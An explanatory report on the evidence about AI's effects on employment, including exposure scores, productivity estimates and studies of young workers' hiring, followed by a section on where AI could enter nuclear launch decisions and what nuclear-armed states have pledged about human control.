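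A firm that adopts AI first may grow by taking customers from its competitors, whose workers then lose their jobs, so total employment depends on the elasticity of the whole industry. The formula also leaves out new tasks and assumes that hours per worker stay the same. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automated reviews inside organisations, cautions that saved hours do not necessarily lead to redundancies, since an organisation may take on more projects or give its staff other work.

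### What exposure scores measure

To apply the example to real occupations, researchers need to know which tasks AI can do. Earlier research showed that the choice of method affects the estimates. Frey and Osborne estimated the risk of computerisation for whole occupations, while Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at tasks. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), task-based estimates often imply a lower risk. An occupation that looks easy to automate may include several tasks that are not easy to automate.

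In 2023, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues created a score that became a standard measure of exposure to language models. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would also require software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Researchers average the scores across an occupation's tasks. The scores reflect the language models of early 2023, and they measure what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for the task.

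In March 2026, Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure" that adds data on actual use. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude users do it often enough at work. It gets full weight where Claude does it automatically and half weight where Claude assists a person. Anthropic then averages the tasks by the time workers spend on them. Suppose a job consists of one task that takes half the day and that Claude fully automates, another that takes a quarter of the day and that Claude assists with, and a third that nobody uses Claude for. Its observed exposure is 62.5%:

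0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

In computing and mathematical occupations, the average score on the 2023 scale was 94%, but observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Observed exposure doesn't count the use of other companies' models, so it understates how much workers use AI.

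Neither score measures displacement, because both leave out demand, wages and employers' decisions, all of which changed the result in the firm of 100. Anthropic cites the example of about a quarter of American jobs that were classed as vulnerable to moving abroad under an earlier measure. A decade later, most of those jobs were still growing at a healthy rate. Observed exposure is slightly linked to official forecasts of job growth to 2034, which are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure. But those are forecasts too, and the 2023 scores alone showed no such link.

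Counting tasks can also mislead because some take up much more of the day than others. In a separate report, Anthropic estimated how much of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully. Claude covered only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but they ranked among the highest because one of those two takes up most of their time. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not their laboratory work, which takes the most time. Even this measure doesn't show whether AI replaces anyone, since a teacher who uses Claude to prepare a lecture still has to give it.

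### From capability to layoffs

Before a firm can cut jobs, AI has to do the work reliably enough. In the same report, when businesses sent Claude tasks through a programming interface, it succeeded at about 60% of those that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. Its success rate fell much more slowly with task length in ordinary chats, where people could correct it along the way. Users probably avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, so both results may overstate what it could do at the time. But the data are from November 2025, and newer systems can do much longer tasks.

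A high success rate may save less labour than it seems to. *The Last Human Gate* points out that the cases left for people may be the time-consuming ones. Suppose AI handles 90% of an insurer's claims, but the other 10% used to take up 40% of the staff's time. The insurer saves at most 60% of its labour, and less if people have to check the routine claims.

Firms also have to connect AI to their records and decide who checks its work. Laws can slow this down or rule it out. Authorising drug refills gets the top score on the 2023 scale, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Anthropic's researchers say use lags behind capability partly because of legal limits, the need for special software, and human checks.

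A firm that needs fewer people can often avoid dismissals by leaving vacancies unfilled. The firm in the example could shrink from 100 workers to 89 this way in little more than a year if 10% of its staff left each year. Applicants lose out, but they don't appear in any count of layoffs. Some may not be counted as unemployed either, because they stay in education or stop looking for work. Early studies of young American workers have found hints of this pattern.

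Fewer junior jobs could also leave firms short of experienced staff later. A junior lawyer learns which clauses cause trouble by reading hundreds of contracts. If AI reads them instead, the law firm saves money now, but in ten years it has fewer people who can check the AI's work. Each firm may hope to hire lawyers trained elsewhere, and if enough firms rely on this, too few will train their own.

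AI takes over complex tasks as well as simple ones. In one exercise, Anthropic removed the tasks Claude covers from each occupation and found that the remaining work required less education in most cases. This is compatible with the worry about beginners, because a new analyst's first assignments, such as summarising reports, already require years of schooling.

### Whether new tasks will employ people

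New tasks create jobs only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who helped develop the task model, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. AGI could then do any new task too, so inventing tasks would no longer guarantee work for people.

In his model, some work is a "bottleneck", meaning that growth is held back without it, and the rest is "supplementary". As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. Wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. If the computing power to do an hour's translation cost $3, employers would have little reason to pay a human translator much more than that.

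Wages need not fall when workers' share of the economy shrinks. If workers earn 60% of an economy of 100, they receive 60. If the economy grows to 10,000 and their share falls to 1%, they receive 100, though the owners of the computers receive far more. Restrepo also does not predict that all jobs will disappear. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" because computing power will go to more important work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) point out in *Discussion* that his predictions concern a world with both AGI and abundant computing resources.

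The best reply to the fear of job loss is that some essential tasks will remain hard to automate. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose a home inspector spends half her day visiting houses and half writing reports. If AI writes the reports instantly, she can inspect twice as many houses, but no more until something speeds up the visits. Her time becomes more valuable because her visits now limit output.

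Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply similar reasoning to whole jobs with an "O-ring" model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In such a job, one badly done task can ruin the rest, so it matters a great deal who does the last few tasks. Employment might not fall until AI can help with every task in the job.

People may also want some work done by a person. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, yet audiences still watch grandmasters. David Autor, another economist who studies tasks, argued in 2015 that automation had historically displaced some labour but also created new demand for it. People might still want human teachers, carers or performers even if AI were just as good, but nobody knows how many such jobs there would be or what they would pay.

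The bottleneck argument is convincing for today's AI, which still fails at many tasks and can't visit a house. It weakens as AI and robots improve, because it relies on tasks that Restrepo expects the economy to automate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether machines will be able to do every essential task, and at what cost.

Many outcomes are possible between full replacement and full recovery. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's simulated share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60% if new tasks offset the automation. The number of new tasks is an assumption in the simulations, so the results show how much new tasks matter but not how many there will be.

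### How much AI raises productivity

Economists also disagree about how much AI will increase output. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the gain in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. In an article for Fortune (2024), he put the share at 4.6% over ten years and the saving at about 14%, which gives a total gain of only 0.66% over the decade.

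In November 2025, Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.1% *a year*, about 16 times as much. It had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI. These estimates implied that AI had cut the time by about 80% on average. Anthropic then assumed that the whole American economy would adopt AI within ten years.

Two inputs account for most of the difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Anthropic's. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of exposed tasks within the decade, while Anthropic applied no such filter. Without the filter, Acemoglu's ten-year gain would rise from 0.66% to about 2.9%, compared with roughly 11% for Anthropic. Most of the remaining gap comes from the time saved on each task. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, puts both estimates into one formula and attributes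 the entire gap to time saved, but the profitability filter matters about as much.

Anthropic's estimate of an 80% time saving is probably too high. It excludes time that people spend checking or fixing Claude's work after the chat, and Anthropic lists controlled trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and less than zero. Under Anthropic's formula, halving the saving to 40% would cut the estimated productivity gain by more than two-thirds. When Anthropic later allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, its estimate of the gain in labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 1.0. *Miracle or Myth?*, a working paper from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, gives a range between Acemoglu's figure and Anthropic's first estimate.

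| Estimate | Total factor productivity, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.06 | Not given |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic, allowing for failures | Not given | About 1.0 |

For AI as it was in 2025, the OECD range is more plausible than either extreme. Anthropic has a commercial interest in high figures, but it also assumed that AI would not improve for ten years, and AI has already improved a lot. Acemoglu relied on experiments with even older tools.

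Even a small productivity gain can reduce employment. If AI does a task only slightly more cheaply than a person, firms may still use it, but prices hardly fall and customers buy little more. Employment in the firm of 100 would then end up close to 80. Larger gains would put more jobs at risk, but would also lower prices further and leave customers with more money to spend on other people's work.

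## What employment data show so far

Nearly four years after the release of ChatGPT, American employment records show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they do show that people in their early twenties are getting fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

### Separating AI from everything else

Nobody can observe what the 2026 job market would have been like without AI, so economists compare occupations. Brookings describes how several teams have matched AI exposure scores with employment records. Suppose that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment grows by 1% in highly exposed occupations and by 5% in the rest. The 4-percentage-point gap is an estimate of AI's effect, but only if both groups would have grown equally fast without AI. Economists test this assumption by checking whether employment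 in the two groups grew at similar rates before 2022.

Several other things changed at about the same time. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and many office workers had started working from home. If any of these changes hurt occupations exposed to AI more than others, the damage would look like an effect of AI in a simple comparison.

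Researchers can remove technology firms from the data, compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates, or compare employees of the same firm. If high interest rates make a bank cut back, its clerks and security guards should both lose jobs, so a gap that opens between them needs another explanation. Remote work could explain it, because only the clerks can work from home.

Another approach is to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. This measures AI use directly, but firms that adopt AI early may be better managed or faster growing than the others.

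### The payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month, whose occupations were sorted into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. The paper concluded that AI had not caused widespread displacement.

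Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed jobs. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. It was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

Older workers had no comparable gap. Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that AI took the jobs of a fifth of young workers. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these firms fell by only 1.9%.

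Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost the most exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The gap has also grown. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (The first version of the study, published that August, put the decline at 13%, but used a different calculation.)

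Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the decline in young workers' employment, although Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed them. Rates most affect occupations such as construction, which have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for rates left the estimated decline almost unchanged. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies can't account for most of the gap, because removing technology firms and computer occupations made little difference.

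The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. Some of that fall reversed the earlier rise. But if it were only a reversal, it should have stopped by November 2022, when the two groups were back at about their pre-pandemic positions.

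The result weakens most when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 points to 9 in one sample, and from 19 to 6 in a second, where the remaining gap could be due to chance. The data can't distinguish between two explanations for this drop. The pandemic may have damaged students' education, making employers less interested in new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or the adjustment may hide a real effect of AI, which is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

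ADP's payroll data also overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey's answers. The decline at white-collar firms is therefore fairly well supported, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country.

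Comparisons within the same firm point in the same direction but are less stable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' own summary, acknowledges that these estimates became more sensitive to technical choices after they improved their data. The economists don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

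Junior hiring has also fallen outside ADP's customer base. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, junior workers' share of new hires is 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026). Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work may be the main reason. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. Both are harder when everyone is at home, so employers with remote staff have reason to prefer experienced workers.

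Remote work and AI affect largely the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. Across occupations, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, so in a study that measures only exposure to AI, the effect of remote work may look like an effect of AI.

To separate the effects of remote work and AI, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from 2017 to 2025. They first estimated each effect alone. In occupations one standard deviation above average in suitability for remote work (such as financial analyst), the junior share of hires fell 1.7 percentage points more than in average occupations. In occupations one standard deviation above average in AI exposure, it fell 1.3 points more. When they estimated both effects together, the figure for remote work fell only to 1.4 points,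 but the one for AI fell to 0.4. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later moved away from junior hiring more than similar firms that hadn't.

Junior workers' share of hires had already fallen by about 5 points when ChatGPT came out, according to the economist David Deming's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. This suggests that something other than AI started the decline. Joshua Mask of Temple University (2026) reached a similar conclusion about pay. He found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work were earning less than those in other occupations, but found no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

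Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed occupations shrank only from 18 points to 15. They then copied the other study's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and job adverts and define "junior" by role and work history, while the payroll study uses age.

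Payroll records are a better measure of how many people a firm employs, but Lambert and Schindler cover four countries and far more hires. Remote work probably explains much of the fall in junior hiring before ChatGPT, but it explains two later findings less well. The payroll gap widened by another four points in the year to June 2026, when remote work was no longer new. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to Claude, and did not appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

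### Studies that find little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could observe who actually used AI. In late 2024, they worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accountancy and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users.

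Chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours. Even for people who used them every day, the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 2%. But work inside firms had changed. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used them for work, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users in those workplaces had taken on new tasks, such as checking what AI had written.

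Humlum and Vestergaard also found a fall in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations, similar to the American one. But the fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This is some of the strongest evidence against blaming AI, because firms that use a technology should be the first to replace people with it. It isn't conclusive, because the comparison would miss AI's effects on firms without chatbots. Such a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that uses AI.

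The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), which covers the whole American workforce, reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use. The researchers also found no sign that more of the unemployed were coming from jobs exposed to AI, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that their findings were much the same in 2026.

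These results are compatible with the payroll study. In ADP's data, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than 10% of workers, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.006), which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. Unemployment figures also leave out graduates who stay in education.

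The Danish study mostly measures what happened to people who already had jobs, while the payroll study finds the harm among people trying to get one. Entry-level hiring can therefore fall while pay and employment stay stable for nearly everyone else. The Danish data also end before AI agents were in wide use, and seven months before the payroll gap reached 15%. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for its cause. AI is a plausible contributor, but nobody has yet measured its share well.

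### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, which brought the total since January to 142,393, according to the German report *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026). This total is 2.6 times the figure for the same months of 2025 in ConsumerAffairs' *Here's why it's so hard to find a job* (2025). The table combines these counts with the half-year figures in Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026). The row for July to October comes from subtraction.

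| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–June 2026 | 101,743 | 443,604 | 23% |
| July–October 2026 | 19,658 | 173,585 | 11% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

AI's share rose partly because other cuts fell. The 2025 total included almost 300,000 cuts linked to the Trump administration's reduction of the federal government. The monthly count is also erratic, and a few large announcements can change it. The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reported that in October "market and economic conditions" overtook AI as the most common reason given for cuts in 2026.

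Employers choose which reason to give for layoffs, and "we are adopting AI" may please investors more than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down". CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) mentions the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose by about 600% after it announced a move into AI. Some cuts also result from the cost of AI rather than its abilities. In his firm's statement on the April count, Andy Challenger said that the money for the lost roles was going to AI whether or not AI was doing the work. Those people still lost their jobs because of AI, but cutting staff to pay for data centres does not show that software can replace them.

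A firm that announces job cuts may also spread them over several years, make some of them abroad or cancel them. The count excludes unfilled vacancies, and the payroll study suggests that firms adjust mostly through hiring.

November's announcements came from a wider range of industries. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%* (2026), Challenger said that insurers and consumer goods makers were now citing AI. He named Procter & Gamble and Allstate in Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), but said the two had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI.

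The number of job cuts that employers have blamed on AI is small for a country the size of the United States. The total over eleven months was less than the 181,000 first claims for unemployment benefits that Americans made in the last week of November alone, and that was the lowest weekly number since 1969.

### Unemployment and the forecasts

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, but unemployment fell to 4.0%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but far below the monthly average of 166,000 in 2023 and 2024.

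Slow job growth is weaker evidence that AI is displacing workers than it used to be. Because of retirements and tighter immigration, the US economy needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The article also reports that there were 1.09 job openings for every unemployed person, but that young Americans were finding it very hard to enter the job market.

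The number of people outside the US labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). This suggests that the low unemployment rate is not hiding a growing number of people who have given up looking for work, even though the labour force shrank by about a million in a year. Investment in AI, including the building of data centres, has led to some additional hiring in factories and construction.

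The best-known forecast by the head of an AI company came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Neither had happened by May 2026, the early end of that range. At November's labour force, 10% unemployment would mean about 17 million people out of work, compared with the actual 6.9 million. The range runs to May 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet. His focus on entry-level jobs fits the payroll study, but the 11% fall it found among young workers in exposed occupations is much smaller than the 50% loss he warned of.

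In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne classed occupations that held 47% of American jobs as at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what computers might become able to do, though many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses. A decade later, American unemployment was below 4%.

Economists' forecasts have mostly been milder. Acemoglu forecasts a very small gain in productivity over ten years, but that can't be checked until the 2030s and doesn't include a figure for job losses. Samuel Tombs of the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. He also blames higher interest rates, so even an accurate forecast would not show how much AI had contributed.

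### What has helped displaced workers before

Losing a long-held job can reduce a person's earnings for years. In 1993, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used records from Pennsylvania to show that experienced workers who left struggling firms had yearly earnings about 25% lower over the long term.

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time, up to 26 weeks in most American states. It protects households well in the short run. The economist Jonathan Gruber estimated in 1997 that people who lost their jobs cut their food spending by about 7%, and would have cut it by 22% without benefits. But the insurance doesn't compensate people whose next job pays less.

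Retraining has a mixed record. In a large randomised trial at American job centres in the 2010s, personal help from staff raised people's earnings, but also offering them funded training had no clear added benefit within 30 months. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a more generous American programme for workers displaced by imports, did better. Benjamin Hyman compared applicants assigned to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones, and found that people who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain faded towards the end.

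Wage insurance pays people who accept a new job at lower pay. Under the same trade programme, eligible workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The result is encouraging, but it comes from older workers, many of them in manufacturing. The scheme could be less effective if a whole profession were short of jobs.

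All three were designed for people who have lost a job. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance and has no previous wage to insure. Lambert and Schindler suggest that, if AI is responsible, governments may need measures such as wage subsidies for junior staff. If remote work is responsible, employers could fix much of the problem themselves by changing how they train and supervise beginners. They cite a study of a fully remote firm, where new employees who started in person were later more productive and less likely to leave.

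## Where AI could enter a nuclear launch decision, and what states have promised

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on many people and machines. AI could influence the decision at almost any point, even if the leader still makes the final choice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that choice. Several of them have said much less about the sensors, analysis and options that a leader relies on.

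### From detection to launch

The American procedure is the best documented, because former officers and officials have described it. It is most rushed when an attack is already under way. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. To launch land-based missiles before they were destroyed, a president would have to finish every step in that time. The exact time each step takes is secret, so the rough times below are based on public estimates, many of them by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades.

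| Step | Rough time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles | About a minute for satellites, several more for radar | Tell missiles from other heat sources and combine sensor data |
| Officers assess whether the attack is real | About three minutes | Estimate the probability of an attack and summarise the evidence |
| The president confers with advisers and hears the options | Six to twelve minutes, or less for a submarine attack | Predict the enemy's response, and rank or revise options |
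| The president proves their identity and the Pentagon sends the order | A few minutes at most | Find working communication links and detect intruders |
| Crews launch | A minute or two for land-based missiles, about 15 for submarines | Replace the crew, or steer a weapon after launch |

The time pressure comes partly from policy. American submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so a president could wait for the facts and still retaliate. A president could also consider using nuclear weapons first, weeks into a war. Intelligence reports would then matter more than missile warnings, and AI could influence those reports long before anyone discussed a launch.

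In detection, machine learning could find patterns that fixed rules miss, and some former officials want to use it more. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning greatly. Whether AI would cause fewer false alarms or more is disputed. Outsiders don't know which algorithms American warning systems use.

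"Left of launch" is a military term for stopping an enemy missile before it takes off, for example by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI is entering the systems that predict launches and that this could encourage pre-emptive strikes. Its main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract, whose software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 right. That 78% is hard to interpret without knowing what the software predicted, because a program that forecast "no launch tomorrow" every day would be right most of the time but miss every launch. A contract for strategic forecasting also doesn't show that the forecasts reach nuclear commanders.

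During the assessment, officers compare satellite and radar data and report how confident they are that an attack is real. AI could estimate that probability for them or choose which signals they see first. The Pentagon already plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that joins sensors and commanders across the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes three parts of the plan, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI central to the second. Integrating nuclear command is one of the plan's five lines of effort. But in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the network and measure progress, so the plan is weak evidence of what is in use.

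The president would choose mostly from options that planners had written in peacetime. AI could therefore affect a launch decision months in advance, if planners used it to pick targets or to model how an enemy would respond. It could also help them revise a plan during a crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, warn that language models may influence the assessments and options that reach leaders even where people still make the decision. War plans are closely guarded secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much planners use software to write them.

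AI is of little use when the president reads out a code to prove their identity, or when crews check an order against codes in a safe. Ordinary software can compare codes without error. AI is more useful for protecting the network that carries the order.

In an American missile field, two officers in an underground launch centre have to act together, and normally a second centre must also send the launch command. The officers are the last people who could notice that something is wrong or refuse, though they don't judge whether the war is justified. A machine would carry out a valid order faster and would never refuse.

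Software can also control a weapon after people have launched it. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In November 2025, the American delegate told a UN committee that Russia had tested Poseidon while the committee was meeting, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). A person could order the launch of such a weapon and then leave days of navigation to software.

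### Perimeter

Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", is the nearest thing to automated nuclear retaliation that any state is known to have built. Most public knowledge of it comes from Blair, who described it in 1993, from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

In their accounts, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks and radiation, while the system checked whether it could still reach the military leadership. If the sensors detected explosions and nobody answered, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. These rockets would broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles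 below as they flew across the country.

The Soviet Union tested the command rockets in flight, and Perimeter entered service in 1985. In 2011 the head of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that it still existed and was on duty. Its present condition is much less certain, because Russia hasn't published how it has modernised Perimeter, whether the system is ever switched on in peacetime, or whether any part of it uses machine learning. The original design relied on a short list of fixed conditions, so it didn't need AI in the modern sense.

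Accounts also differ on how automatic Perimeter is. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a version with no people in it and that the authorities rejected the idea. If he and Yarynich are right, Perimeter is only partly automatic, since officers in the bunker make the last decision. But those officers would be cut off from their superiors and would know little beyond the sensor readings, so they would have little basis for refusing to launch.

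Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who is sure his country will retaliate even after his death has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. That argument is sound, but only if the system never mistakes some other disaster for an attack and the leader trusts it enough to wait.

To prepare for the loss of its leaders, the United States relied on other means, such as command aircraft with a general on board and a legal line of succession. In 2019 two American nuclear specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the country build its own "dead hand" because new missiles would leave presidents too little time to respond. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control.

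### American practice in 2026

In June 2026, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in War on the Rocks that the nuclear use of AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for the time being. Some work continued, including on cybersecurity for nuclear command, but the Pentagon was mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

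Officials have consistently said that humans must make the final decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could inform commanders faster but that a human had to stay in the decision loop. The Trump administration, Britain and France repeated a similar pledge at the United Nations in October 2025.

AI can affect a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command system. If an intelligence agency uses AI to judge whether an enemy is preparing for war, its report can reach the president through the same advisers who would present the nuclear options. The AI tools the Pentagon has adopted for conventional war could therefore matter more in a nuclear crisis than the few it has adopted for nuclear command.

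A nuclear scenario also came up in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over the company's limits on military use of Claude. The Washington Post reported that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic denied that he had said this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The question was hypothetical and concerned missile defence rather than a launch decision, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for either.

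### What the nuclear states have promised

The American promise began as one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of its nuclear policy. It committed the United States to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A national commission on AI had recommended restrictions in 2021. McGuire recalled that when he suggested a promise that year, defence officials found the idea odd and wondered why anyone would hand such decisions to AI. He thinks the sentence got into the review partly because officials had more pressing things to argue about.

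Congress added a statement of policy to the defence authorisation act for 2025, which President Biden signed in December 2024. Under this policy, the military's use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. This puts human control into American law, but with no penalty for breaking it. A later administration could not repeal the law without Congress, though it could rewrite a nuclear posture review on its own.

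In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The two governments had held formal talks on AI that May, but those are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call the statement an agreement, but he considered it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting.

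| Commitment | Who made it | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| Joint pledge, repeated October 2025 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Leaders' statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
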